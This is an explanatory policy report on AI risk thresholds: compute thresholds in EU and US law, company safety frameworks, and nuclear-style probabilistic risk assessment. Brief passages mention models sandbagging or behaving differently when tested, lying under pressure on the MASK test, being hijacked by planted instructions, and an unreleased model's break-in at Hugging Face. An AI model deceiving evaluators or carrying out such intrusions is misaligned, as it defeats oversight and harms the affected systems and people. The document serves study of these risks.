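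To contest the presumption, a company has to argue that its model "exceptionally" presents no systemic risk, according to the law firm Pinsent Masons. The company bears the burden of proof, according to *EU Commission* (2025), a summary of the official guidelines by the law firm Orrick. The Commission considers how far the model exceeds the threshold and anything else that affects its capabilities. If the company loses, the model counts as posing systemic risk from the moment it met the legal conditions.

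The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold. *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk* (2026) argues that the Commission could designate ESM3, a biology model trained with 10²⁴ FLOP, a tenth of the threshold.

The American order, which President Biden signed in October 2023, set its threshold as a stopgap until the Secretary of Commerce could define better technical conditions. Companies training models above it had to tell the government about their training plans, their protection of the finished model, and the results of red-team tests, in which testers try to make a model misbehave. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (Pistillo and Villalobos, 2025) found no known model above the threshold at the end of 2024. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. xAI's Grok-3, the first model that the research institute Epoch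 AI estimates to have passed 10²⁶, came out the following month.

In 2024, California nearly adopted a threshold through SB 1047, a bill that would have covered models that took more than 10²⁶ operations and cost more than $100 million to train. To account for technical progress, an earlier draft would also have covered any model that could be expected to perform as well as one trained with 10²⁶ operations in 2024. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the final bill and, in his veto message, questioned whether regulation should depend on cost and computation at all, rather than on a system's actual risks.

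Newsom then requested a report from experts. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) concluded that thresholds are often imperfect but necessary, and that policymakers should be able to replace the metric as well as change its value. California and New York both later used a threshold of 10²⁶ operations.

### Estimating a model's training compute

A language model learns by predicting the next token, which is a word or part of a word. Each prediction takes about two operations for every parameter (the adjustable numbers inside the model), one multiplication and one addition. Calculating how to correct the parameters afterwards takes about twice as many. That makes six operations per parameter for each token, so the total is

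*C* ≈ 6 × *N* × *D*,

where *C* is training compute, *N* is the number of parameters and *D* is the number of training tokens.

Meta's Llama 3.1 405B has 405 billion parameters and learned from 15.6 trillion tokens. The estimate is

6 × (4.05 × 10¹¹) × (1.56 × 10¹³) ≈ 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP,

nearly four times the EU threshold. Erben and colleagues report that a detailed calculation, which allows for the extra work of processing long texts, gives 4.06 × 10²⁵, so the simple formula is only about 6% too low.

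Llama 3.1 is a dense model, which means that it uses every parameter for every token. Many newer models are divided into subnetworks and use only a few of them at a time. Only the active parameters count in the formula, because the others perform no operations. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model released in December 2024, has 671 billion parameters but uses 37 billion for each token. It learned from 14.8 trillion tokens, so the estimate is

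6 × (3.7 × 10¹⁰) × (1.48 × 10¹³) ≈ 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

DeepSeek-V3 was trained with about a third of the compute set by the EU threshold, even though it is the larger model by total parameters. If all 671 billion parameters had been active, training would have taken about 6 × 10²⁵ FLOP, well above the threshold.

A second method estimates training compute from the hardware. It multiplies the number of chips by their peak speed, the training time and the share of peak speed achieved, typically 20% to 60%. Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B on 16,384 Nvidia H100 chips, each with a peak speed of about 10¹⁵ operations per second. At 40% of peak speed, they would have taken about 67 days to perform 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations.

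Erben and colleagues recommend that regulators rely mainly on the hardware method because it reveals less about a model's design. They also recommend that regulators ask companies for estimates from both methods, since a large gap between them would be a reason to investigate. The two methods usually agree to within a factor of two, even when outsiders have to guess some of the inputs.

### The case for the metric

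The main advantage of training compute is that a company can estimate it before training begins. A large training run takes months and needs thousands of chips, so the company has to plan it in advance. Capability tests require a trained model, and user numbers are available only after release.

Measuring training compute also adds little cost, because companies already track it as a major expense. The threshold exempts small firms, which can't afford training runs of this size. Calculating compute takes two multiplications, which leaves less room for argument than judging whether a chatbot's answer is dangerous. Porter found that institutions adopt impersonal procedures like this when others distrust their judgement.

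Checking whether a company has reported the right inputs is harder. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) finds that neither the EU Act nor the American order created an independent technical way to verify reported compute or detect undisclosed training runs. Regulators therefore depend on companies' own figures, much as the insurance institute's researchers depended on Waymo for its mileage. Erben and colleagues suggest using cloud providers' records, protecting whistleblowers and investigating models that perform unusually well for their declared compute. They add that it is unclear whether the Commission has the legal authority to demand cloud providers' data.

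### How capable models stay below the threshold

Developers keep finding ways to get the same performance from less compute, through better data, model designs and training methods. Increasingly capable models can therefore fall below a fixed threshold. Heim and Koessler expected this to happen gradually. A year later, Erben, Heim and colleagues warned that breakthroughs in efficiency tend to come suddenly, and cited DeepSeek's models as the latest sign of the trend.

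Another gap is whether to count training after the main run, such as fine-tuning on specialised examples. Heim and Koessler wanted to exclude this training because it usually added only about 1% to the compute. DeepSeek later spent about 20% of the compute for its reasoning model R1 on it. Erben and colleagues recommend counting, by default, all computation that directly contributes to changing the released model's parameters. The EU Act's preamble also includes fine-tuning, while the American order was unclear on this point.

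Companies can also build on existing models. In distillation, a new model learns from the outputs of an older and usually larger one. Pistillo and Villalobos estimate that this and similar kinds of reuse can cut the compute required by a factor of up to about ten. A model that would need 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP from scratch might need only 5 × 10²⁴, half the EU threshold. Enlarging a smaller trained model instead of starting from scratch saves 20% to 76% of the compute.

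Accounting rules that close these gaps are difficult to write. If the older model is fixed and only supplies outputs, Erben and colleagues would count the compute used to produce those outputs but not the compute used to train the model. They would count only the largest model when a developer combines several trained models into one, so ten models of 10²⁵ FLOP each would count as 10²⁵ FLOP, not 10²⁶. They chose this rule for practicality and accept that a company could use it to hide compute, although they had seen no evidence of companies doing so.

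The EU has a separate compute threshold for businesses that modify someone else's model. For modifications to systemic-risk models, the threshold is a third of 10²⁵ FLOP, according to Pinsent Masons's summary of the Commission's position. A business can stay below it and still change a model substantially, since fine-tuning often takes very little compute.

The most serious gap is inference compute, the compute spent when people use a model. A model can often solve a harder problem if it reasons for longer, or makes many attempts and picks the best. Pistillo and Villalobos estimate that using 100 to 1,000 times the normal compute for an answer can make up for about 100 times less training compute. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) gives the example of a capability that would normally require 10²⁶ FLOP of training but needs only 10²⁴ if the model uses more compute on each answer. None of the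 threshold regimes the paper reviews, including the EU's, counts inference compute. The extra cost recurs with every answer, which discourages companies from offering the extra compute to millions of users, but that cost would matter much less to an attacker who needs only one working method of breaking into a bank.

These techniques have ordinary commercial uses, so a company may end up below the threshold without trying. But the threshold also gives companies a reason to stay below it. The legal scholar Sandra Wachter, whom Pistillo and Villalobos quote, argues that companies can optimise their models to fall under it without making them less dangerous, which is another example of Goodhart's law. *The Limits of Thresholds*, a policy paper by Cohere, an AI developer that such rules could affect, also objects that factors other than compute determine a model's capability and risk.

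### The reply that it is only a first filter

Heim and Koessler accept most of these objections. They respond that compute should only be used to identify models that need closer examination, and that capability tests should then determine which safeguards a model needs. They also argue that developers who deliberately stay below the threshold will generally get a weaker model than the same training method would produce with more compute.

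This reply works well for harmless models above the threshold, whose developers have to pay for an evaluation that can show no further safeguards are necessary. It works less well for dangerous models below the threshold, because nothing prompts anyone to test them. In the EU, the Commission can designate such models individually, but it has to notice them first. LexisNexis' *EU AI Act systemic-risk designations* (2025), a legal news summary, describes the Commission as under-resourced.

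### How many models are above each threshold

The best public counts come from Epoch AI, and other researchers mostly build on its data. Pistillo and Villalobos used that data to count about 20 models above 10²⁵ FLOP at the end of 2024. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) gives about 30 in April 2025, with two above 10²⁶. Epoch AI's own list, which runs to about mid-2025, has 33 models at or above 10²⁵ and another 22 that might meet that threshold.

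Epoch AI rates only nine of those 33 estimates as high-precision, because many developers publish too little information for a direct calculation. For many of the others, it infers compute from the model's benchmark scores. When it tested this method on models with known compute, the estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. The method put the Chinese model Qwen-2.5 72B at 1.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, above the EU threshold, but the true figure was 7.9 × 10²⁴, below it. Estimating compute from a model's capabilities is also somewhat circular, because the law uses compute to predict those capabilities.

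xAI's Grok 4 had the largest training run that Epoch AI has estimated, at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, or 50 times the EU threshold. The compute used to train leading language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. At that rate, a threshold set at the size of the largest run would be a fifth the size of the largest run a year later.

Forecasts made in 2025 therefore show the number of models above each threshold rising quickly. The table gives 90% confidence intervals for Kumar and Manning. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) instead bases its ranges on a conservative and an aggressive scenario.

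| Forecast | Date | Above 10²⁵ FLOP | Above 10²⁶ FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, May 2025 | Start of 2027 | – | About 30 (10 to 80) |
| Kumar and Manning, April 2025 | End of 2028 | 165 (103 to 306) | 81 (45 to 148) |
| Epoch AI, May 2025 | Start of 2030 | – | 235 (61 to 528) |

Both forecasts cover only "notable" models, such as those that are widely used or highly cited, so they don't show how many models regulators will have to deal with. Epoch AI also treats all versions built on the same training run as one model, so DeepSeek's V3 and R1 count once. The EU's rules don't cover models available only outside the EU, but they may cover some modified versions that the forecasts leave out. Erben and colleagues' projections run to August 2026, and their range for models above 10²⁵ was 25 to 2,007, which is too wide to be much help to a regulator deciding how many staff to hire.

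### The dispute over the EU threshold

The EU AI Act, as published on ai-act-law.eu, requires the Commission to amend the training compute threshold when necessary to reflect the state of the art, such as better algorithms or more efficient hardware. The Commission can do this through a delegated act, a kind of secondary legislation, without reopening the whole law.

There are good arguments for moving the threshold in either direction. Models now need less compute to reach a given capability, which is a reason to lower it. But a lower threshold would cover many older and weaker models, and the Commission has limited staff to assess them. A reason to raise it is that society may adapt to a capability that once seemed dangerous, for example by using AI to find and fix the software flaws that hackers exploit.

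Erben and colleagues recommend raising the threshold to 10²⁶ and reviewing it twice a year, to cover the 10 to 20 most advanced models. Of the models with a figure in Epoch AI's list, only Grok-3 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 would have remained above the new threshold. GPT-4 and Llama 3.1 405B would have fallen below it.

Regulators could also tie the threshold to the largest training run so far. A threshold of one tenth of that run would now be about 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, based on Grok 4. In Kumar and Manning's median forecast, a rule of this kind would capture 14 to 16 models a year from 2025 to 2028. However, companies would find it harder to plan because a competitor's training run could raise the threshold. The rule would also keep capturing only the largest models, even if smaller ones had become dangerous.

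France and Germany pushed for a higher threshold to ease the burden on their own companies, according to *EU countries will soon be informed on updating 'systemic' AI model threshold* (Bertuzzi, 2025). Epoch AI estimates that two models from the French company Mistral took 1.1 × 10²⁵ and 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train, so a threshold of 10²⁶ would exclude both. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, a prominent AI safety advocate, also supported a revision, along with a rebuttal mechanism that would let companies challenge a model's classification. The law already allows such challenges, but only in exceptional cases. National governments and safety advocates could therefore agree that the threshold was out of date without agreeing on how strict the rules should be.

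In July 2025 the Commission planned to brief member states in September on updating the threshold, and it preferred to keep the matter separate from its wider effort to simplify EU digital rules. LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026) reports that an internal note from February 2026 listed a review of the threshold as a priority for the year and work on the criteria for systemic risk as a lower priority.

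By 9 April 2026, the Commission still had not committed to changing the 10²⁵ FLOP threshold, although observers expected tens of models to cross it in the following months (Bertuzzi, 2026, *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*). Enforcement began in August, and in September Ansari still listed the same threshold as in force.

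## Capability thresholds in AI companies' safety frameworks

Training compute can mark a model for closer examination, but tests are needed to show what the model can do. Most leading AI companies have published a safety framework, a policy that sets out which capabilities or risks trigger which safeguards. A typical framework sets capability thresholds. For example, the company promises to add certain protections before releasing a model that could help an amateur make a biological weapon.

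METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, introduced the idea of safety frameworks in 2023, and Anthropic published the first one that September. According to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), sixteen companies promised at a summit in Seoul in May 2024 to write a framework, and twelve had done so by December 2025. Companies use the capability thresholds in these frameworks in decisions, which is the second level of uptake. California and the EU now require frameworks, but each company defines its own thresholds.

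Most of these thresholds are described in words, even though many of the tests used to assess them produce numbers. xAI published numerical limits in 2025 and removed them in 2026. Anthropic used test scores to show that its models were not dangerous, but stopped when the models began to pass most of the tests.

### From threat scenario to safeguard

A framework starts from a threat scenario. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) describes one in which a terrorist with basic technical training, but no expertise, makes a known biological or chemical weapon. A model reaches OpenAI's "High" capability threshold if it gives such a novice meaningful help beyond what the tools available in 2021 provided.

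OpenAI then tests whether a new model has reached the threshold. Its automated tests cover five stages, from the initial idea to the release of the agent, and include questions on troubleshooting laboratory work. OpenAI runs them on a version of the model that almost never refuses, because an attacker might find a way past the refusals. For each test, it sets an "indicative threshold" in advance, which is a score suggesting that the model may have reached the capability. A score above this threshold can lead to slower and more expensive work, such as expert red-teaming or laboratory studies.

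The Safety Advisory Group, made up of senior staff, reviews the results and advises OpenAI's leadership, which decides. If the model reaches the "High" threshold, OpenAI must strengthen its security against theft and have safeguards against misuse in place before release. A second threshold, "Critical", covers a model that could help an expert develop a highly dangerous new pathogen. OpenAI has promised to halt development of a model that reaches this threshold until it has specified adequate safeguards.

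Numbers in this process can measure the model's capability or how well the safeguards work. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, argue that a framework should link these two measures. For instance, a company might promise that if a model solves more than half the problems on a virology test, its filters will block 99.9% of dangerous requests. The company would also have to explain why those two numbers together keep the risk acceptably low.

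### xAI's two limits

METR names xAI, which makes the Grok models, as one of two companies that emphasised quantitative benchmarks much more than the rest. In February 2025, xAI's *Risk Management Framework (Draft)* (2025) included a placeholder limit, "e.g. 15%", for the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of questions about practical laboratory work on which expert virologists average 22.1%. In the version of August 2025, xAI (2025) did not set a limit on that test. It instead made release conditional on two others:

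- The model must answer fewer than 1 in 20 restricted questions about biology and chemistry. xAI wrote the questions with SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation.
- The model must have a dishonesty rate below 1 in 2 on a test called MASK.

Neither limit is a capability threshold. The answer rate measures a safeguard, and the dishonesty rate measures how the model tends to behave.

A limit of 1 in 20 is loose for questions about weapons. If each question had an independent 5% chance of being answered, someone who asked 14 questions would have about an even chance of getting at least one answer. The limit also treats all restricted questions alike, so a model could still pass if it refused every request for general planning advice but answered a few questions about the most dangerous laboratory methods.

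MASK (Model Alignment between Statements and Knowledge) compares a model's answers to neutral questions with its answers under pressure to lie. For example, a chatbot counts as dishonest if it correctly states that a product has a fault, then denies it after being instructed to protect sales. A factual mistake does not count as dishonesty. xAI used the test as an indicator of loss of control, the danger that people can no longer direct a model or shut it down. Under xAI's framework, a model would pass if it lied in less than half of these cases, but xAI gave no reason for choosing that threshold.

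*xAI's new safety framework is dreadful*, a post on the forum LessWrong, calls the limits "near-meaningless" because meeting them provides little evidence of safety. It also points to an exception, absent from the framework, that xAI made for a coding model, Grok Code Fast 1. xAI argued that the model's MASK result was not a serious concern, since few people would use the model as a general assistant.

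Another weakness of the limits is that they can leave out risks that a company measures. xAI's *Grok 4.20 Model Card* (2026), released in April, reports that the model answered 0% of harmful chat requests, after rounding, and only 1% or 2% when users tried to jailbreak it. The violation rate was 30% on AgentHarm, which tests whether an agent will carry out harmful tasks. Attackers also succeeded in a third of attempts to hijack the model with instructions planted in material it was working on. xAI had no limit for either of the last two results, so they could not block the release.

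xAI (2025) kept both limits in an update at the end of December and repeated that it planned to add more. Six months later it removed them. Under the framework that took effect on 30 June 2026, xAI (2026) will release a model only if it finds the risks acceptable, and it bases the final decision on "an overall judgment" of all the evidence, including how reliable the tests were.

### Anthropic's uplift trials

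Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy originally matched capability thresholds to AI Safety Levels, which were sets of required safeguards. A model needed the third level, ASL-3, if it could significantly help people with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain and then use a weapon of mass destruction. Quizzes can't measure this directly, since a model may know a lot of biology without being much use to an amateur. Anthropic therefore ran uplift trials, which measure how much better people perform a harmful task with a model than without it.

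*Human uplift trials* (2025), part of the nonprofit Future of Life Institute's comparison of AI companies, describes Anthropic's trial of its May 2025 model, Claude Opus 4. Groups of 8 to 10 people had up to two days to write a complete plan for acquiring a bioweapon. Anthropic hired the participants through the contractors SepalAI and Mercor. The control group could use only basic internet resources, while another group also had Claude with its safeguards removed. The consulting firm Deloitte graded the plans with a detailed rubric that covered the key steps. The institute listed no comparable trial for the other six companies it examined, including OpenAI and Google DeepMind.

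The usual summary of such a trial is the uplift factor, the average score of the people with the model divided by the average score of the control group. *RSP Evaluations*, an unofficial summary of Anthropic's tests of a 2026 model, Claude Mythos Preview, gives figures for a later trial in virology. As *RSP Evaluations* reports, the control group averaged 0.27 out of 1, and the group using Mythos Preview as an agent averaged 0.68. The uplift factor was

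0.68 / 0.27 ≈ 2.5.

To use this factor in a decision, a company has to set bounds before it sees the result. Suppose it decides that a factor below 2 rules out dangerous help and a factor above 5 demonstrates it. A result of 2.5 would do neither. Small groups make such inconclusive results more likely. With nine people in each group and individual scores that typically vary by 0.2 around the average, the 95% confidence interval for a factor of 2.5 would run from about 1.5 to 4.2, so the company could not be sure whether the true factor was above or below 2.

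The uplift factor also depends on the company's choice of baseline, which is another version of the denominator problem. Anthropic gave its control group ordinary internet access, OpenAI's threshold uses the tools available in 2021 as its baseline, and Google DeepMind's uses a world without generative AI. As free AI tools improve, a control group with internet access will write better plans, and the uplift factor will fall even if the model under test is just as dangerous.

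Anthropic reported that people with access to Claude Opus 4 scored much higher and had substantially fewer critical failures than people without it, as quoted by AI for Less Suffering, a third-party site. In separate testing, experts found that the model increased the risk at some stages of acquiring a weapon but made critical errors that would have stopped many real attackers, according to The Stack's *Claude 4 of blackmail, bioweapons and bad code*.

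Anthropic applied its stricter ASL-3 safeguards to Claude Opus 4 as a precaution, which its policy allowed, although tests had not established whether the model had crossed the threshold. Anthropic's *Activating ASL-3 protections* explains that the model had performed so much better than its predecessor that the company "could not rule out the need" for ASL-3.

### Why low scores are more informative than high ones

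Making a biological weapon takes many skills, and most tests cover only some of them. If a model cannot explain how to grow a virus, it probably cannot guide an amateur through the whole process. Even if it can, the amateur may still fail because of poor technique, missing equipment or a mistake that the model doesn't detect. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026 to meet legal requirements, likewise cautions that some tests can help rule out that a model has reached a threshold, but that passing them does not establish that the model has reached it.

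A calculation shows how large the difference can be. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a new model is dangerous. A dangerous model would score above the line on a biology test 95% of the time, and a harmless one 60% of the time, because many harmless models also know the answers. If the model scores below the line, the probability that it is dangerous falls to

(0.10 × 0.05) / (0.10 × 0.05 + 0.90 × 0.40) ≈ 1.4%.

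If it scores above the line, the probability rises only to

(0.10 × 0.95) / (0.10 × 0.95 + 0.90 × 0.60) ≈ 15%.

Suppose that a year later, harmless models also score above the line 95% of the time. A high score would then leave the probability unchanged at 10%. Researchers call such a test saturated. *RSP Evaluations* reports that Claude Opus 4.6 scored 48% on the Virology Capabilities Test and Claude Mythos Preview 57%, both more than twice the experts' average. A limit near that average would no longer distinguish between leading Anthropic models.

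Low scores are reassuring only if the testers have got the best performance out of the model. OpenAI treats the result of any one round of testing as a lower bound on what the model can do, because people later find better tools and prompts for it. A model might also hold back during a test, which researchers call sandbagging. xAI noted in its 2025 frameworks that a model may behave differently if it can tell it is being tested.

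### Anthropic's change of policy

In February 2026, Anthropic rewrote its policy, partly because of this problem. The company wrote that fixed capability levels had turned out to be "far more ambiguous than we anticipated" (Anthropic, 2026). Its models now passed most of the quick biology tests, so it could no longer make a strong argument that the risk was low, but the tests didn't show that the risk was high either. A large laboratory trial that Anthropic supported also gave ambiguous results. Such studies take so long that stronger models are available by the time they finish.

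Ambiguity was only part of the reason. Anthropic had hoped that crossing a threshold would persuade governments and competitors to act, but an uncertain result gave it a weak case to present to them, and American policy had shifted towards growth and competition. Some of the safeguards for more capable models also looked impossible for one company to implement alone. Anthropic cited a RAND report which found that security against the most capable state hackers was not currently achievable and would probably need help from national security agencies.

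According to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the research organisation GovAI, Anthropic's original policy committed the company to pause development and release if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next level. The new policy separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of what its competitors do from what it recommends for the whole industry. Anthropic argues that if a careful company paused alone, the least careful companies would set the pace. It also promised to publish a risk report on its models every three to six months, with outside review in some circumstances, and a list of nonbinding safety goals on which it will grade itself.

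The current version, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), still defines its threshold for chemical and biological weapons in words, and the threshold is close to the old one. Anthropic says it cannot yet specify in detail which tests will determine whether a model has crossed a threshold. The policy calls for developers to make "a strong argument" that their models will not make a catastrophe significantly more likely. Such an argument resembles the safety case for driverless cars.

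Anthropic does use numbers for AI systems that automate AI research. A model would cross this threshold if it could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost, or if AI progress doubled in speed, plausibly because of automation. Anthropic defines doubling as two years' progress in one. For example, if computing power and algorithms each normally improved threefold in a year, their combined effect would be a ninefold gain, and doubling the pace would produce an 81-fold gain (9 × 9) in a year. Someone would still have to judge how much of the acceleration came from automation and how much from extra staff or chips.

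### Verbal thresholds at OpenAI and Google DeepMind

OpenAI also sets a numerical threshold for automated research. One way for a model to reach its Critical threshold is to produce a new generation of improvement in a fifth of the time it took in 2024 and keep up that pace for several months. Anthropic's threshold is a twofold acceleration rather than a fivefold one, so the same rate of progress could meet Anthropic's threshold but not OpenAI's.

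OpenAI and Google DeepMind both define their thresholds for weapons and hacking in words rather than numbers. The table gives their thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. Google DeepMind's is from version 3.0 of its Frontier Safety Framework, as METR quoted it in December 2025.

| Company | Threshold | Numbers in the framework |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Meaningful help for novices in creating known threats, compared with the tools of 2021 | Preset scores on automated tests, and the speed of AI research |
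| Google DeepMind | Help for people with low to medium resources that causes additional expected harm "at severe scale" | None in the threshold itself |
| Anthropic | Significant help for people with basic technical training | The cost and speed of AI research |
| xAI | Risk that xAI does not judge acceptable | Both limits removed in June 2026 |

Google DeepMind calls its thresholds Critical Capability Levels. It identifies the main ways a model could cause severe harm, then the minimum capabilities a model would need to do so. "Expected harm" is the probability of an event multiplied by the damage it would do, so the threshold could in principle be a number. But the wording includes no figure for the probability or the damage.

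OpenAI says its 2026 tier system "quantifies" capabilities, but it defines the tiers with words such as "meaningful" and "substantial". To decide whether a model has reached a tier, OpenAI makes a "holistic judgment" that accounts for how reliable the tests are. xAI's June 2026 framework has a very similar passage.

OpenAI first applied its Critical threshold in 2026, to a model called Astra. A model can meet the threshold by finding unknown flaws in "many hardened real-world critical systems" and building working attacks on them without human help. In August, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that Astra had reached the threshold. On 1 September, OpenAI confirmed in *Path to Astra* (2026) that Astra had reached it.

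Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks. OpenAI was concerned that the model might have seen the answers in training, so it built a new test from 20 flaws that had become public more recently. During that test, Astra found and used two flaws that nobody had reported. In expert-led assessments, Astra then took over a computer through its web browser and gained full control of a well-protected operating system from an ordinary user's account.

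This is much stronger evidence than a high score, because Astra did the kind of thing that the threshold describes. It still left room for judgement, because OpenAI's announcement describes attacks on a browser and an operating system but doesn't explain how many systems count as "many". OpenAI delayed parts of Astra's development and release while it strengthened its safeguards. The company itself wrote the threshold, decided that Astra had crossed it and, in the same announcement, judged the safeguards sufficient.

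OpenAI had already begun to revise the framework in August. Its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) explains that the company needs a broader approach to the risks of developing and testing models internally. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) links the revision to Astra's capabilities and to another unreleased OpenAI model's break-in at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

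### Twelve frameworks against the standards of other industries

Stelling and colleagues at the nonprofit SaferAI assessed the twelve frameworks that companies had published by late 2025. They used 65 weighted criteria, adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria cover how a company identifies, analyses and reduces risks, and how it assigns responsibility for them. The researchers published a score for each company on each criterion, along with the passages supporting it and a suggestion for improvement.

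Anthropic had the highest overall score, 34%, and Cohere the lowest, 8%. The median was 18%. The researchers also combined the best score any company achieved on each criterion into a hypothetical framework, which scored 54%. A company could reach this score by adopting practices that its competitors have already adopted.

| Area | Best existing practices combined | Median |
|---|---|---|
| Governance | 75% | 20% |
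| Reducing risks | 54% | 21% |
| Identifying risks | 47% | 16% |
| Analysing and evaluating risks | 39% | 17% |

Companies could improve most in governance, where they can copy established practices such as internal audits. Copying would help least in analysing and evaluating risks, which includes setting thresholds. Every company scored below 25% on defining its risk tolerance, the maximum risk it will accept. Stelling and colleagues wanted companies to express this as a probability and a severity of harm, which would make it a risk threshold. Companies mostly used words such as "severe" and "acceptable" without stating measurable conditions.

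These scores measure what companies have written in their frameworks, and a company may do more or less than it has promised. The researchers acknowledge that their scoring involved judgement and measured whether a commitment was present rather than how good it was. The criteria also favour one side of the dispute over numbers, because a company scores higher for stating a measurable risk tolerance even if it has no sound way to estimate the risk. The low scores are better evidence that outsiders cannot hold companies to their frameworks than that the companies' models are unsafe.

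The assessment also predates the changes that Anthropic and xAI made in 2026. Stelling and colleagues had already found that some companies had weakened commitments without clear justification. In July 2026, the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* found that frameworks had become fuller but still had "weak teeth", and sometimes lacked quantitative thresholds, independent audits and clear authority over decisions.

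### Fixed numbers or judgement

Companies give several reasons for avoiding fixed numbers. Microsoft cites flexibility. In an explanation quoted by METR, it says that qualitative thresholds suit different models and uses while knowledge of how to assess these risks is still developing. Microsoft adds in its newer *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026) that it wants a framework durable enough to accommodate better tests as they appear. The history of the virology test supports this argument, since a limit set in early 2025 would have been out of date within about a year.

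Anthropic argues that the science of testing cannot yet give definitive answers. An exact threshold would then offer false precision, as the uplift factor does when its confidence interval extends well beyond the bound. Companies also have a competitive reason to avoid strict numbers, since a company that commits to one may fall behind others that don't. OpenAI's framework allows it to relax its safeguards if another developer releases a similarly dangerous model without comparable protection. OpenAI must first confirm that this has happened, acknowledge the change publicly, judge that the overall risk won't meaningfully increase, and remain more protective than the other developer. Stelling and colleagues warn that if several companies measure risk relative to one another, standards could fall across the industry.

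Critics reply that nobody can enforce a vague threshold. The post *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* objects that the 2025 version doesn't say how confident OpenAI must be that its safeguards work, and so "isn't much of a commitment". Stelling and colleagues found that most companies use phrases such as "may consider" and "as appropriate" even for major steps like pausing development. A company that promises only to consider a pause can continue development without breaking its promise.

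The law may make companies even more reluctant to use numbers. Stelling and colleagues note that California can fine a company up to $1 million for violating its own framework, although it is unclear what counts as a violation. It is much easier to prove that an answer rate of 1 in 15 breaks a limit of 1 in 20 than to prove that a company was wrong to call a risk acceptable. A company that publishes a numerical limit therefore risks a penalty that a competitor with a vaguer framework can avoid.

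A numerical threshold is not enough for enforcement if outsiders can't check whether it has been met. xAI's restricted questions were part of an internal benchmark, so the public had to rely on xAI to report the answer rate. xAI also had not shown how a 5% answer rate related to the risk of an attack.

Companies could make more use of numbers without basing final decisions on them alone. OpenAI already does this internally when it compares automated test results with its indicative thresholds. It can stop investigating after a low score or study the model more deeply after a high one. If OpenAI published those thresholds before testing a model, outsiders could check whether it had investigated when it was supposed to, though the final decision would still depend on judgement.

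## Probabilities of catastrophe: nuclear regulation as a model for AI

Unlike a capability threshold, a risk threshold directly limits the likelihood of harm, for example to one chance in a million per year of an accident that kills a thousand people. Proposals for risk thresholds in AI often cite nuclear power, where American regulators adopted numerical safety goals in 1986. The regulators took almost forty years to adopt these goals, and a plant still doesn't have to meet them to get a licence.

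### Reactor safety before probabilities

The first American reactor safety rules dealt with the distance between reactors and the public. In 1947, the Atomic Energy Commission, which both promoted and regulated nuclear power, set up a committee of experts, soon led by the physicist Edward Teller. According to Bartel's (2016) history, *WASH-1400 The Reactor Safety Study*, the committee calculated how many miles away people should live by multiplying the square root of the reactor's power in kilowatts by 0.01. A 250,000-kilowatt reactor at Hanford, a weapons site in Washington State, therefore needed a clear radius of 5 miles. Hanford was remote, but it was too small to contain the clear areas that all its reactors required.

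Regulators came to rely instead on "design-basis accidents". Engineers listed the accidents they considered credible, such as a loss of outside power, and designed the plant to withstand each one. They left out events they considered possible but not credible, such as a meteor strike. This approach made plants safer but gave no estimate of the remaining risk.

Early attempts to calculate that risk failed. General Electric, which ran Hanford, tried in 1953 and gave up within eight months, partly because its statisticians did not understand reactors and its engineers did not understand statistics. A 1957 government study described the alarming consequences of a worst-case accident but could not determine its probability. Some of the experts consulted refused to give a number because it would imply that the probability was knowable. In 1965, a contractor estimated the chance of a catastrophe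 at between 10⁻⁸ and 10⁻¹⁶ per year. At the lower figure, a reactor would run on average for about 700,000 times the age of the universe before a major accident.

The Atomic Energy Commission did not publish the 1965 work. When Senator Mike Gravel, a critic of nuclear power, asked for it in 1970, the commission refused but promised a new study. This became the Reactor Safety Study, usually called WASH-1400 after its document number. Norman Rasmussen, an engineering professor at MIT, led the team of more than 50 people that published a draft in 1974 and the final report in October 1975.

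### Fault trees and event trees

Serious accidents were too rare for Rasmussen's team to estimate their probability by counting them, so the team divided each possible accident into steps and estimated the probability of each step. This method, called probabilistic risk assessment, uses two kinds of diagram.

An event tree starts with something going wrong and follows what happens next. Suppose a reactor's cooling pipes spring a small leak once in 1,000 years. The emergency cooling then fails 1 time in 100, and the core melts. The containment building around the reactor fails in 1 of 10 such meltdowns, and radioactive material escapes. The frequency of an escape by this route is

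1/1,000 × 1/100 × 1/10 = 1 in 1,000,000 per year.

A fault tree works backwards from one failure to its causes, and it can supply the probabilities for an event tree. In this example, the emergency cooling fails if both of its pumps break down or if an operator switches them off by mistake. Each pump breaks down 1 time in 20, so both break down 1 time in 400, or 0.25%. If the operator's mistake has a probability of 0.75%, the probability that the cooling fails is about 1%, the figure used above.

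The calculation for the pumps assumes that they break down independently. But if the same mechanic has serviced both of them incorrectly, they will fail together, which engineers call a common-cause failure. If this happens 1 time in 100, the probability that the cooling fails doubles to about 2%, and the frequency of a radioactive release also doubles. An analyst who overlooks such failures will make a plant with many backup systems look much safer than it is.

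### The Reactor Safety Study and its critics

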